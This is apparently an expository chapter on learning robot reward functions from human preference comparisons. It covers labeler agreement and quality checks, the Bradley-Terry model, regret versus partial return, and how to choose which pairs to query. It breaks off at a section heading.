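In 2017, the four-legged Ant robot learned better from human answers than from the program's, which fits the idea that people help most early on. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues found it less useful than people's preference for upright robots. People also helped in the racing game Enduro, where an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car and so learns little from the score. They rewarded any progress toward overtaking, and the agent they taught did better than one trained on the score with the same algorithm.

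In most of the other video games, people's answers worked as well as the program's synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues list human error as one possible cause, along with two others. Different contractors labeling the same run may have applied different standards. They also worked at an uneven pace, so many of their answers could cover a narrow range of behavior. Part of what looks like poor judgment may therefore come from scheduling, which a team can fix more easily.

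Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected a larger set of human labels for *Uni-RLHF* by hiring about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They compared three labeling procedures on a simulated left turn across traffic. In the first, workers saw only the task description. In the second, they also saw five examples with an expert's analysis. In the third, the team also checked answers against a small set labeled by experts and discarded work below a threshold. Each addition improved accuracy, and the full procedure reached 98 percent agreement with the experts.

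That figure measures how well people can apply written rules. The instructions put reaching the finish and avoiding a collision first, and average speed decided the remaining cases. Two people following those rules should nearly always agree. The same workers would probably agree less often about which of two safe turns felt more comfortable.

Yuan and colleagues then trained policies on the labels, using fixed sets of recordings. In the three driving tasks, policies trained on the crowd's labels succeeded 71 percent of the time on average, compared with 63 percent for synthetic labels and 70 percent for a hand-written reward with eight terms. Most of the crowd's lead came from the left turn. On nine sets of recordings of simulated walking, hopping and running robots, the outcome depended on the training method. With one algorithm, the crowd's labels and the synthetic labels gave average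 scores of 73.3 and 73.7, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. With another, they gave 51.9 and 74.8, but a different kind of reward model reversed the order, to 71.8 and 63.3. Because the ranking can flip like this, a test with a single algorithm is weak evidence about whose labels are better.

### Agreement on videos of robot arms

In recent measurements, how well people judge videos of robot manipulation depends heavily on what they are asked. The easiest question is whether the robot completed the task. In *PROVE* (2026), a second annotator gave the same verdict as the first on 95.4 percent of 1,000 attempts. The first annotator followed a fixed rubric and usually needed only the starting scene and the final camera views.

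Comparing how well two robots performed is harder. For *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had three people choose between videos of simulated arms, without allowing ties. All three agreed on 78.5 percent of pairs in one set and 80 percent in another. Two of the three still agreed on each remaining pair, so any two people gave the same answer about 86 percent of the time on average. They would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.7. This is high, but the researchers had balanced the sample across outcomes, so it presumably included many easy pairs in which one robot succeeded and the other failed.

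Agreement was lower on a real two-armed robot. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (Garg, Xing and colleagues, 2026), six people compared paired videos without knowing which policy produced each one. With 20 scenes per task, Fleiss' kappa was 0.45 for pushing and 0.37 for pouring. The raters still favored one policy in 68 and 75 percent of comparisons, respectively, far more than chance would explain. Answers this noisy can rank two policies because individual disagreements average out, but a single answer is a weak guide to which video was better.

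People have particular trouble judging physical details that are hard to see. *RIFT* (2026) asked raters to compare simulated scenes that AI agents had rebuilt from photographs. Two raters gave the same answer on 69.3 percent of pairs when judging visual quality, but on only 48 percent when judging whether a robot could manipulate the objects. With three options (win, lose or tie), chance agreement is about a third if raters use them equally. The raters saw scenes, not robot clips, but judging a grasp requires estimating the same small clearances and contacts.

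Changing what annotators are asked to record can improve their judgments. *Grana* (2026) had 12 people annotate 100 manipulation trajectories. Reviewers accepted 76 percent of the annotations when annotators scored progress directly with numbers, and 90 percent when they instead marked subtasks and the quality of stretches of movement. The second method was also faster, taking 1.5 minutes per minute of video instead of 2.6. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), in which people compare two policies in the same simulated scene, reports that requiring a written reason made answers more accurate, but describes this as an observation and gives no figure.

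### Practice, fatigue and shifting standards

Kaufmann and colleagues note that labelers can become more accurate as they grow familiar with a task, but put in less effort when they are tired or bored. There is little direct evidence on how large these effects are for robot clips. One person in Metcalf's crowd study gave 1,897 answers, but the study doesn't compare people's early answers with their later ones.

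People's standards can shift even in a short session. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analyzed scores that 50 people gave in real time while watching agents learn three simple games, for five or ten minutes per game. The same person gave very different scores to similar-looking behavior. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward an agent for trying things at first and later expect it to reach the goal. They also mention fatigue and lapses of attention but measured neither. Their evidence is a plot that groups behavior by how similar the images look, so some of the variation in scores may come from differences that the plot misses.

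Shifts in a labeler's standards over time should affect comparisons less than ratings of single clips, because the labeler judges both clips in a pair by the same standard at the same moment. But a person who preferred the livelier robot in round one may prefer the steadier one in round eight, and the reward model has to fit both answers.

Whether training people helps depends on the rule they are taught. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, participants learned a rule for choosing between clips, practiced it with feedback and then labeled 50 pairs. One group learned to judge how far each clip fell short of the best possible behavior. Their answers led to near-optimal behavior more often than an untrained group's did. Another group learned to add up the rewards within each clip, and their answers produced comparatively poor results. Both groups had practiced,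 so practice alone doesn't explain the difference.

### A procedure for checking labelers

Each measure misses different problems, so a team should collect all three in every round of training. For a round of 200 pairs, the following checks add about a fifth to one person's work and require a second person to label half the pairs.

1. **Known answers.** Mix in 20 pairs whose answer the team has established independently, for example with a force sensor that recorded how hard the gripper squeezed. Include some close pairs. If every check pair shows a success next to a disaster, a careless labeler will pass.
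2. **Repeats.** Show 20 of the pairs again later in the session, with left and right swapped. A habit of clicking on the left video then shows up as inconsistency.
3. **Shared pairs.** Have two people label the same 100 pairs without seeing each other's answers, and correct their agreement for chance.
4. **A record by round.** Draw the ordinary pairs from the current policy and write down all three results. An average over the whole project would hide a decline near the end.

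Suppose two people, A and B, answer the question about which robot handled the glasses more gently, with these results for 100 shared pairs:

| | B: left | B: right | B: equal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: left | 34 | 6 | 5 | 45 |
| A: right | 5 | 33 | 2 | 40 |
| A: equal | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 42 | 42 | 16 | 100 |

They gave the same answer on 34 + 33 + 9 = 76 pairs. To find out how much of this chance would produce, multiply the two people's rates for each answer and add the results:

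0.45 × 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.42 + 0.15 × 0.16 = 0.38

Cohen's kappa, the version for two people, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.76 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.61

Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If A and B each marked 85 percent of attempts as successful, they would agree 74.5 percent of the time by chance, and 76 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.06. Kappa also depends on how many close pairs the sample contains, so values from different rounds are comparable only if the mix of pairs is similar.

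The checks are imprecise when samples are small. A labeler who repeats 18 of 20 answers is 90 percent consistent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent. One poor round is a reason to review the videos with the labeler, and several in a row justify retraining or replacing them.

Together, these results help locate the problem. If people contradict themselves, they may be tired, or the clips may be too similar in quality to rank. If each person is consistent but they disagree with one another, the instructions probably don't say how to weigh a trade-off, such as speed against gentleness, and asking about each quality separately may resolve it. If people are consistent and agree but misjudge comparisons with known answers, they are probably missing something that the video doesn't show clearly. A second camera or a sensor might help in that case, but more labelers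 won't.

When several people label every pair, a majority vote counts careful and careless labelers equally. Chhan and colleagues instead estimate each person's reliability from the pattern of agreement across all the pairs, without needing any known correct answers, and weight the votes accordingly. In their simulated crowds of 7 to 15 labelers, this beat the majority vote in most cases, especially when some labelers were much worse than others. The method assumes that people make mistakes independently, so it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

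## Turning choices into a reward function

A reward model scores every step of the robot's behavior, but a labeler only says which of two clips is better. Training the model on these choices requires a formula for how likely a person is to choose a clip, given both clips' scores. Nearly all systems use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

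### From scores to a probability

The reward model takes the state and action at one step and returns a number. The sum of these numbers over a clip is the clip's score, R. For clips A and B, the Bradley-Terry model sets the odds of a person choosing A at

P(A) / P(B) = exp(R(A)) / exp(R(B))

The two probabilities add up to 1, so

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

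The probability that a person prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is easier to minimize. Each pair contributes

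loss = −[μ ln P(A) + (1 − μ) ln P(B)]

where μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a tie. This is the *cross-entropy loss*.

Suppose clip A scores 2.0 and clip B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.82 = 0.20. If they chose B, which had a probability of 0.18, the loss is 1.70. If they called it a tie, the loss is 0.95, and the program can reduce it to 0.69 by making the two scores equal.

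At each training step, the program adjusts the network to lower the loss. The more unexpected an answer is, the harder it pushes on the scores. In the example, choosing A pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.18, and choosing B pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.82. The push is the same for every step in a clip, because the clip's score is a plain sum and the answer doesn't identify which moment decided the choice.

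### Allowing for careless answers

Under the formula so far, a person almost never picks a much worse clip, but real labelers sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. One such click on a pair with a score difference of 10 produces a loss of 10, as much as 50 correct answers like the one above. The program may distort the reward model to reduce that loss.

Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. A random answer picks A half the time, so the probability becomes

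P′(A) = 0.9 × P(A) + 0.05

This can't fall below 0.05, which means that no single answer can cost more than −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

| Lead of the clip the person rejected | Loss under the plain formula | Loss assuming 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

The push on the scores also shrinks. At a lead of 10, it drops from about 1 to less than 0.001, so the answer has almost no effect. This helps if the click was a mistake, but it also slows the correction of large errors in the reward model.

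The 10 percent rate of random answers is an assumption, which a team can check using pairs it showed to the same person twice. Someone who answers at random 10 percent of the time gets 5 percent of obvious pairs wrong, so their two answers to an obvious pair should match about 90 percent of the time.

### Fitting a large network to a few hundred answers

A neural network can easily memorize 700 comparisons without learning anything that carries over to new behavior. Christiano and colleagues added three safeguards.

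The reward function comes from an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The samples are drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. The program rescales each network's rewards separately and then averages them, which reduces the effect of any one network's errors. Disagreement among the three can also help decide which pairs to show people next.

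Training also uses regularization, here a penalty on large network weights. For each network, the program holds out about 37 percent of the comparisons for testing and adjusts the penalty to keep the loss on them between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio would suggest that the network is memorizing answers. The penalty also limits the size of the scores. Under the plain formula, once a network ranks every training pair correctly, it can always lower the loss further by doubling all its scores, although this teaches the robot nothing new.

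Finally, they shifted the rewards to an average of zero and scaled them to a constant spread before training the policy. Reinforcement learning often includes this normalization, but it is especially appropriate here because comparisons don't determine where zero should be.

### The missing zero point

Suppose the clips that scored 2.0 and 0.5 each have 30 steps. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises the scores to 32.0 and 30.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability is still 0.82. In general, adding a constant c to every step adds c × L to the score of any clip with L steps. When two clips have the same length, these additions cancel out and the predicted probability doesn't change.

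Subtracting 1 from every step gives scores of −28.0 and −29.5, which fit the answers equally well. Both clips look good under one version of the reward model and bad under the other, and more forced choices can't establish which version is right. Ties don't help either, because they only indicate that two totals are equal. The reward model can therefore rank two attempts at putting away a glass, but it has no threshold for an acceptable attempt. A team that needs a threshold, for instance to decide when to stop the robot, has to get it from absolute judgments like "success" or "both unacceptable".

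The constant makes no difference to the robot's training if every run has the same length, because it adds the same amount to every run's total. If runs end at different times, it can change which behavior is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so it does best by getting there quickly. A learned reward that is 2 points higher at every step predicts the same choices between clips of equal length, but under it the robot gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

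There are two common remedies. Christiano and colleagues gave every run a fixed length and replaced the rule that ends a run after a fall with a penalty that the robot had to learn about. The other remedy is to pad a finished run with extra steps whose reward is fixed at zero. If one of two 30-step clips reaches the goal after 10 steps, adding a constant c to the reward for each ordinary step raises that clip's score by 10c and the other's by 30c. The constant no longer cancels out, so the person's choice provides information about it, which can make clips that end early valuable in training.

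### What a choice between unfinished clips means

The sum of rewards within a clip is its *partial return*. Using it as the score assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. But most clips stop before the robot has finished, and viewers can often tell what is likely to happen next.

To include the future, the program needs the *value* of a state, which is the total reward the robot could still collect from there if it acted as well as possible. Knox and colleagues propose scoring clips by *regret*, or how far the behavior falls short of the best that was possible from the start. When actions have predictable effects, it is

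regret = value at the start − (reward in the clip + value at the end)

A third option, the *bootstrapped return*, adds the reward so far to the value the person expects from the final state. It leaves out the starting value.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it scrapes the wall and escapes. The numbers below are illustrative, and both cars have the same starting value for simplicity.

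| | Heading for the wall | Scraping past it |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Reward in the clip (partial return) | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −50 | 0 |
| Regret | −5 − (0 − 50) = 45 | −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 − 50 = −50 | −5 + 0 = −5 |

With partial return, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 99 percent of people will choose the car that is about to crash, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. With regret or bootstrapped return, it predicts that almost everyone will choose the car that escapes.

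Regret measures only how well an arm acts from where it starts, but bootstrapped return also tends to be higher when the starting position is better, so the two can rank clips differently when the clips start in different situations. Suppose one arm starts with a glass already above the shelf, where the value is 10, and fumbles, so that reward plus final value is only 8. Another arm starts with its glass still in the rack, where the value is 3, and moves perfectly. The first has the higher bootstrapped return, 8 against 3, but a regret of 2, while the second has no regret.

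Regret and partial return also treat luck differently. In the general definition, regret adds up how much worse each action was than the best available action, regardless of what happened next. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win still adds regret, because it was a poor decision, but the winnings count toward partial return.

Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret is enough to identify the best policies, while choices based on partial return may not be. For example, a robot might choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better. If the win were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe action would be better. But someone who always picks the clip with the higher partial return ranks a win above safety and safety above a loss in both cases,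 so we can't tell from their choices which action is better. A less consistent person's choices would be more informative, because people make more mistakes when two clips are close in value, so we can use the error rate to estimate how large the differences are.

### Which rule people follow

Knox and colleagues tested the two rules on choices by 50 people recruited online. The participants learned a delivery game in which a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50, with small costs and gains along the way. After practicing, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths, and the study obtained 1,812 usable answers in total.

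Regret predicted these answers better than partial return. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent for a typical answer. So people's choices reflect where a path starts and ends, but regret left most of their behavior unexplained.

The difference mattered most when there were few answers. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, reward functions fitted using regret produced near-optimal driving more often than those fitted using partial return. With about 180 or more, both always produced near-optimal driving, although regret usually still did slightly better. The comparison included a second batch of pairs that the researchers had collected specifically to help partial return. Without that batch, partial return did worse than driving at random.

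The study is good evidence that partial return poorly describes how people choose, but it covers a game whose rewards the participants had been taught in dollars. Someone watching a robot fold shorts hasn't been taught such values and may find it harder to judge the best possible next move.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that if people choose by regret but a program assumes they choose by partial return, the program learns an approximation of the *advantage function*. This function gives 0 to the best action in each state and a negative number to every other action, whose size is how much worse that action is. The program then treats these numbers as rewards.

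This mistake is fairly harmless. If the advantages are exact, the same policies remain best. The robot may even learn faster, because each step's score already accounts for the action's long-term consequences. In small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less training with learned advantages than with the true reward.

Using the advantages as rewards is risky because the best action in each state should score exactly 0, and comparisons don't guarantee this. If the scores come out slightly too high, the robot may find a loop of actions with a positive total and repeat it forever. If they come out too low, every extra step lowers the total, and the robot may try to end the run even when it should keep going. In 75 of 1,080 training runs, using the advantages as rewards led to different performance from taking the highest-scoring action in each state. In 73 of those 75, the sign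 of the best loop's total correctly predicted which approach did better. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of a run moved the scores closer to where they should be, but didn't fully correct them.

Advantages are also less portable than rewards. A reward represents what the person wants. Advantages also depend on the robot and its setting, because they indicate which action is best there. If the robot gets a new gripper, the person still wants the glass on the shelf, but the best way to move it may have changed.

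### Separating what people want from what they expect

The regret model assumes that the labeler knows how the world works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes what happens when the labeler is wrong. In its example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure on the right. The labeler wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. If we assume that the labeler knows the real layout, we can explain this choice only by concluding that the left side is rewarding in itself.

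They solve this by fitting two functions to the choices: a reward for each step and a value for the final state. The value function captures the mistaken belief about the left edge. The robot then trains on the reward alone, so it heads for the treasure. The same approach could separate a chess player's goal of winning from their belief that capturing a queen helps.

The table shows whether each assumption leads to a reward function that matches the person's goals, given unlimited choices.

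| How the person chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret | Only if their beliefs are right | Only if their beliefs are right | Only if their beliefs are right |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return looks like the safest assumption, but it may require a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy tested it on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who had the same goal but different beliefs. The program recovered the shared goal from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2017 robotics experiments used 700 comparisons per task. These figures aren't directly comparable, since a robot can behave well with an imperfect reward function and a neural network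 can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. Still, collecting 15,000 comparisons from people would be impractical for such a small grid. Using pairs that end in the same state reduced the number needed, because the final values cancel out.

In the 2017 experiments, robots trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward already gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success. Marklund and Van Roy also cite these experiments as a sign that people look ahead, but the comparisons came from a synthetic labeler that only added up the rewards within each clip, so they can't be evidence of human foresight.

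### What labelers think the robot can do

Regret is also calculated as if the robot will act perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption with the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the car sometimes swerves, a labeler who prefers that road may be teaching the car to take a route where it could go over the edge.

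One proposal is to replace the perfect policy in the regret formula with the policy the labeler expects the robot to have. Ideally, the labeler would have in mind the best policy that training on these pairs could produce. A proof shows that if the labeler misjudges the value of one action by δ, the robot's expected total reward falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100 times the misjudgment. The proof assumes one-step clips, answers without random errors, and a policy that can store a separate action for each state.

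In a simulated grid with a cliff, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the robot moved at random and how often the labeler assumed it did. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, but underestimating a reliable robot lowered the score more than overestimating an unreliable one. A robot that never moved at random averaged 7.9 points when the labeler knew this, but only 3.5 when the labeler assumed it moved at random half the time. When the robot did move at random half the time, its score fell only from −7.4 to −8.5 if the labeler assumed it never did.

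The researchers also tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. With 46 people per group, those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers people gave with extremely high confidence.

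After watching the video, people also wrote comments on the car's abilities, and the language model GPT-4 scored how positive these were. Comments scored lower from people who had seen the crash than from those who had seen good driving, which supports the explanation that beliefs drove their choices. But a crash may also make people care more about safety in general, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labelers about the robot's known limits and regularly showing them its current behavior. This seems sensible under either explanation, provided the examples are typical. Labelers also form beliefs about events the camera missed, which cause a different problem.

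### Adapting people to the formula

A team can try to get people to answer the way its formula assumes, instead of looking for a formula that fits people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests this with the delivery game. When the screen showed each path's partial return or regret, people's choices followed that number more closely, and the reward functions learned from those choices were better. This shows that people can adapt, but the method isn't usable because computing the numbers requires the reward function that the team is trying to learn.

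Training people is more practical, although in the first experiment only training in regret led to better driving. The group trained in partial return gave answers more in line with it, and the researchers attribute that group's poor results to the missing zero point and similar gaps in what partial return can identify. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game and then labeled a different game about a spaceship. The effect of training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not noticeably change people's answers, possibly because calculating regret and then learning a new game was tiring. Untrained people's answers were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

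The easiest option is to change the question people are asked. Their answers fit partial return slightly better when the question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" They fit regret better when it was "Which path reflects better decision-making?", but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Both wordings led to better reward functions than "Which path do you prefer?", though each group had only nine people. In a version of the game with random teleportation, asking about decision-making gave inconsistent results.

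### Why most teams still use partial return

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible behavior under the current reward function. That function changes with every training update, so the program would have to solve the task again after each one. In 2022, Knox and colleagues instead approximated the solution from a set of policies prepared in advance, which worked for a small grid with a simple reward. This would be much harder for a robot arm that learns from camera images. Partial return only requires adding up rewards, and most existing methods and software use it.

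Assuming partial return also works reasonably well when people actually choose by regret, as the 2023 analysis shows. Regret and partial return make identical predictions in one common situation, when both runs start in the same state and continue to the end of the task, and actions have predictable effects. Torne and colleagues come close to this by showing whole attempts at a task, as long as the starting positions match.

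Partial return is a reasonable default for short clips if runs have a fixed length or continue with zero-reward steps after they end, and if the question is about what happens in the clip, as in the 2017 instructions. Knox and colleagues warn against relying on partial return without checking, because even with the extra steps, the robot often learns an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a run.

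### Which moments decided the choice

Even if people choose between clips exactly as the partial return model predicts, a clip's score doesn't determine the reward at each step. A score of 2.0 over 20 steps could come from 0.1 per step, or from 2.0 when the gripper closes and 0 elsewhere, and both fit the person's choice equally well. With enough varied comparisons, training can identify the right one, but with a few hundred it may produce an arbitrary version that fails on new behavior.

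Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, estimate which moments in a clip matter. They train a second network to predict what the robot will do next and measure which earlier steps its predictions rely on. They then train the reward model to give those steps a larger share of the clip's score. In simulated tests, this method recovered 20 percent more reward than earlier methods on robot-arm tasks and 15 percent more on movement tasks. On some arm tasks, it reached 80 percent success with half as many comparisons.

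The method assumes that the moments people judge also help predict the future. This makes sense for a grasp, which determines whether the object moves with the arm. The assumption is weaker when a glass clinks against a shelf, because the labeler may choose based on the clink even though it doesn't affect what happens next.

Some reward models also use the history of a run. A burst of speed may look good on its own but lead to a fall, and a robot should open its gripper above the shelf but not above the floor. A model that takes only the current state and action as input may not distinguish these cases. *Preference Transformer* takes the sequence of states and actions and assigns each step a reward and a weight. The clip's score is the weighted sum of the rewards, so a decisive moment can count for more than a routine one.

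### Labelers who disagree

When one labeler prefers speed and another prefers stability, a single reward model trained on their answers learns a compromise. Earlier work treated such disagreement mostly as noise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) limited how far contradictory answers could move the rewards. They forced the reward model's internal description of every step to stay close to a fixed probability distribution, which kept the rewards within a narrow range. They also averaged several reward models, giving more weight to those that departed furthest from that distribution, which they took as a sign of confidence. This restored much of the performance that an existing method had lost to inconsistent answers. But their 100 labelers were programs that shared the same true reward and differed in error rate and short-sightedness,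 so the experiments didn't test the method on people who want different things.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, used answers from real crowds. Their reward model contains four smaller models, called experts, and a router that decides how much each one counts for a given clip. The reward at step t is

r(t) = g₁r₁(t) + g₂r₂(t) + g₃r₃(t) + g₄r₄(t)

where the weights g depend on the whole clip and add up to 1. An extra penalty encourages the router to use all four experts. Without it, one expert took over early in training.

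The table compares PrefMoE with three alternatives. One scores each step separately, and RIME-offline does the same but also filters out suspicious answers. PrefMMT uses the clip's history and is identical to PrefMoE with a single expert. The first two columns give average scores on a scale where 100 is expert performance, and the last gives the success rate.

| Reward model | Walking, hopping and running | Mazes | Robot-arm tasks |
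|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 60.7 | 25.6 | 62.7% |
| RIME-offline | 67.3 | 30.8 | 62.5% |
| PrefMMT | 77.4 | 48.6 | 73.4% |
| PrefMoE | 84.3 | 55.0 | 74.6% |

The largest gains came with the switch to a model that uses history, though that model also has a more elaborate network. Extra experts added about 7 points in the first two columns and almost nothing on the arm tasks, where PrefMoE did worse than PrefMMT at opening a door and closing a window. This may be because the arm answers came from 10 people and the others from 100. In a test on the walking, hopping and running tasks that kept the number of pairs constant, the extra experts made almost no difference with 10 labelers and a large difference with 100. The maze results are less certain, because the paper's text says PrefMMT won on the medium maze, while its table gives PrefMoE the higher score, 65.1 to 60.4.

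PrefMoE was also less affected by wrong labels than PrefMMT. After the researchers reversed an additional 30 percent of the labels on the walking, hopping and running tasks, PrefMoE kept 88 percent of its original score and PrefMMT kept 74 percent.

But PrefMoE's router takes only the clip as input, not the identity of the person who judged it. If two people disagree about a pair, PrefMoE makes one prediction for both and trains the robot on one blended reward. It can apply different standards to different kinds of behavior, but it can't learn that one user wants speed and another wants care. To capture that difference, a team has to record who gave each answer or ask about speed and care separately.

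## Choosing which pairs to ask about

A thousand recorded clips make 499,500 possible pairs, and a labeler may have time to compare only 700 of them. Many pairs drawn at random would do little to improve the reward model. Early in training, both clips often show a Hopper twitching on the ground, so the labeler has no reason to prefer either one. Later, one clip may show the Hopper hopping while the other shows it fallen over, and the reward model can already predict the labeler's answer.

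Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If the reward model gives a probability p that the labeler will pick the left clip, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information in a labeler's answer depends on p, the predicted probability that the labeler will prefer the first trajectory in the pair. It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when p is 0.99, so a labeler would have to answer at least twelve questions with p at 0.99 to provide as much information as one with p at 0.5. Query selection rules try to avoid such predictable questions by scoring many candidate pairs and showing labelers only the highest-scoring ones.

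### Disagreement, entropy and volume removal

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by *ensemble disagreement*. Their program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show people. Each of the three reward models in the ensemble predicted how likely a person was to prefer the left clip, and the program showed people the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. The models were trained on different samples of the same answers, so if their predictions for a pair differ, the answers collected so far probably aren't enough to predict which clip a person would prefer.

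*Predictive entropy* requires only one reward model. The program calculates H(p) for each candidate pair and shows the pairs with the highest values, whose predictions are closest to 0.5. If there are several models, it can average their predictions first.

*Volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2017, suits rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. The program keeps many possible sets of weights, each with a plausibility. After each answer, it multiplies each set's plausibility by the probability of that answer under those weights. It chooses the pair expected to remove the most total plausibility, or "volume". If the average predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is p, the expected share removed is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. For choices between two clips, volume removal therefore ranks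 pairs in the same order as the entropy of the average prediction.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical clips are an optimal question under volume removal. Every set of weights gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer removes half the volume, but it does so evenly across all the weights and the program learns nothing. The rule has worked in practice only because the search usually stops at some other pair that is merely better than its neighbors. Even then, people may be unable to answer. For a robot that can move at 0 to 10 meters per second, the program might ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

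### Information gain and a worked example

Bıyık's team replaced volume removal with *information gain*, which is

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H(average prediction) measures how uncertain the program's prediction of the answer is. The average of H(each prediction) measures how unsure the person would be, on average, across the reward functions they might have. The best questions have answers that the program can't predict but the person can give easily.

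Suppose three equally plausible reward models predict the probability that a labeler will prefer the left clip:

| Pair | Predictions | Variance | Entropy of the average | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.35 bits |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 bits | 0.02 | 0 |

In pair A, the predictions average 0.5, so the entropy of the average is 1 bit. The entropies of the separate predictions are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65. The information gain is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. In pair B, each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their average, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

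Pair A might show one robot putting away a glass quickly, on the left, and another doing it gently, on the right. A model that rewards speed predicts a 0.9 probability that the labeler will pick the left clip, one that rewards care predicts 0.1, and a third predicts 0.5. Most people who care about either speed or gentleness will find the choice easy, and their answer helps identify the right model. If the three models start out equally plausible and the labeler picks the left clip, their probabilities become 0.60 for the speed model, 0.07 for the care model and 0.33 for the third. Pair B might show two equally gentle robots, for which all three models predict 0.5. The labeler will struggle to choose, and either answer leaves the models equally plausible. Entropy and volume removal can't distinguish the pairs because the average prediction is 0.5 for both, so these methods may waste questions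 on pairs that are merely hard.

Ensemble disagreement separates A from B and often ranks pairs much as information gain does, but the two rules differ when predictions are far from 0.5. For example, predictions of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 have the same variance as predictions of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but their information gain is 0.11 bits rather than 0.08 because the person is less likely to answer at random.

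All these calculations assume that at least one of the models is roughly right. If none of them has learned that a clink matters, they may all predict 0.5 for a pair in which one glass hits the shelf, even though any labeler would clearly prefer one trajectory. The program then treats a useful question as uninformative, which is a particular problem for rare hazards.

### Regret and batches

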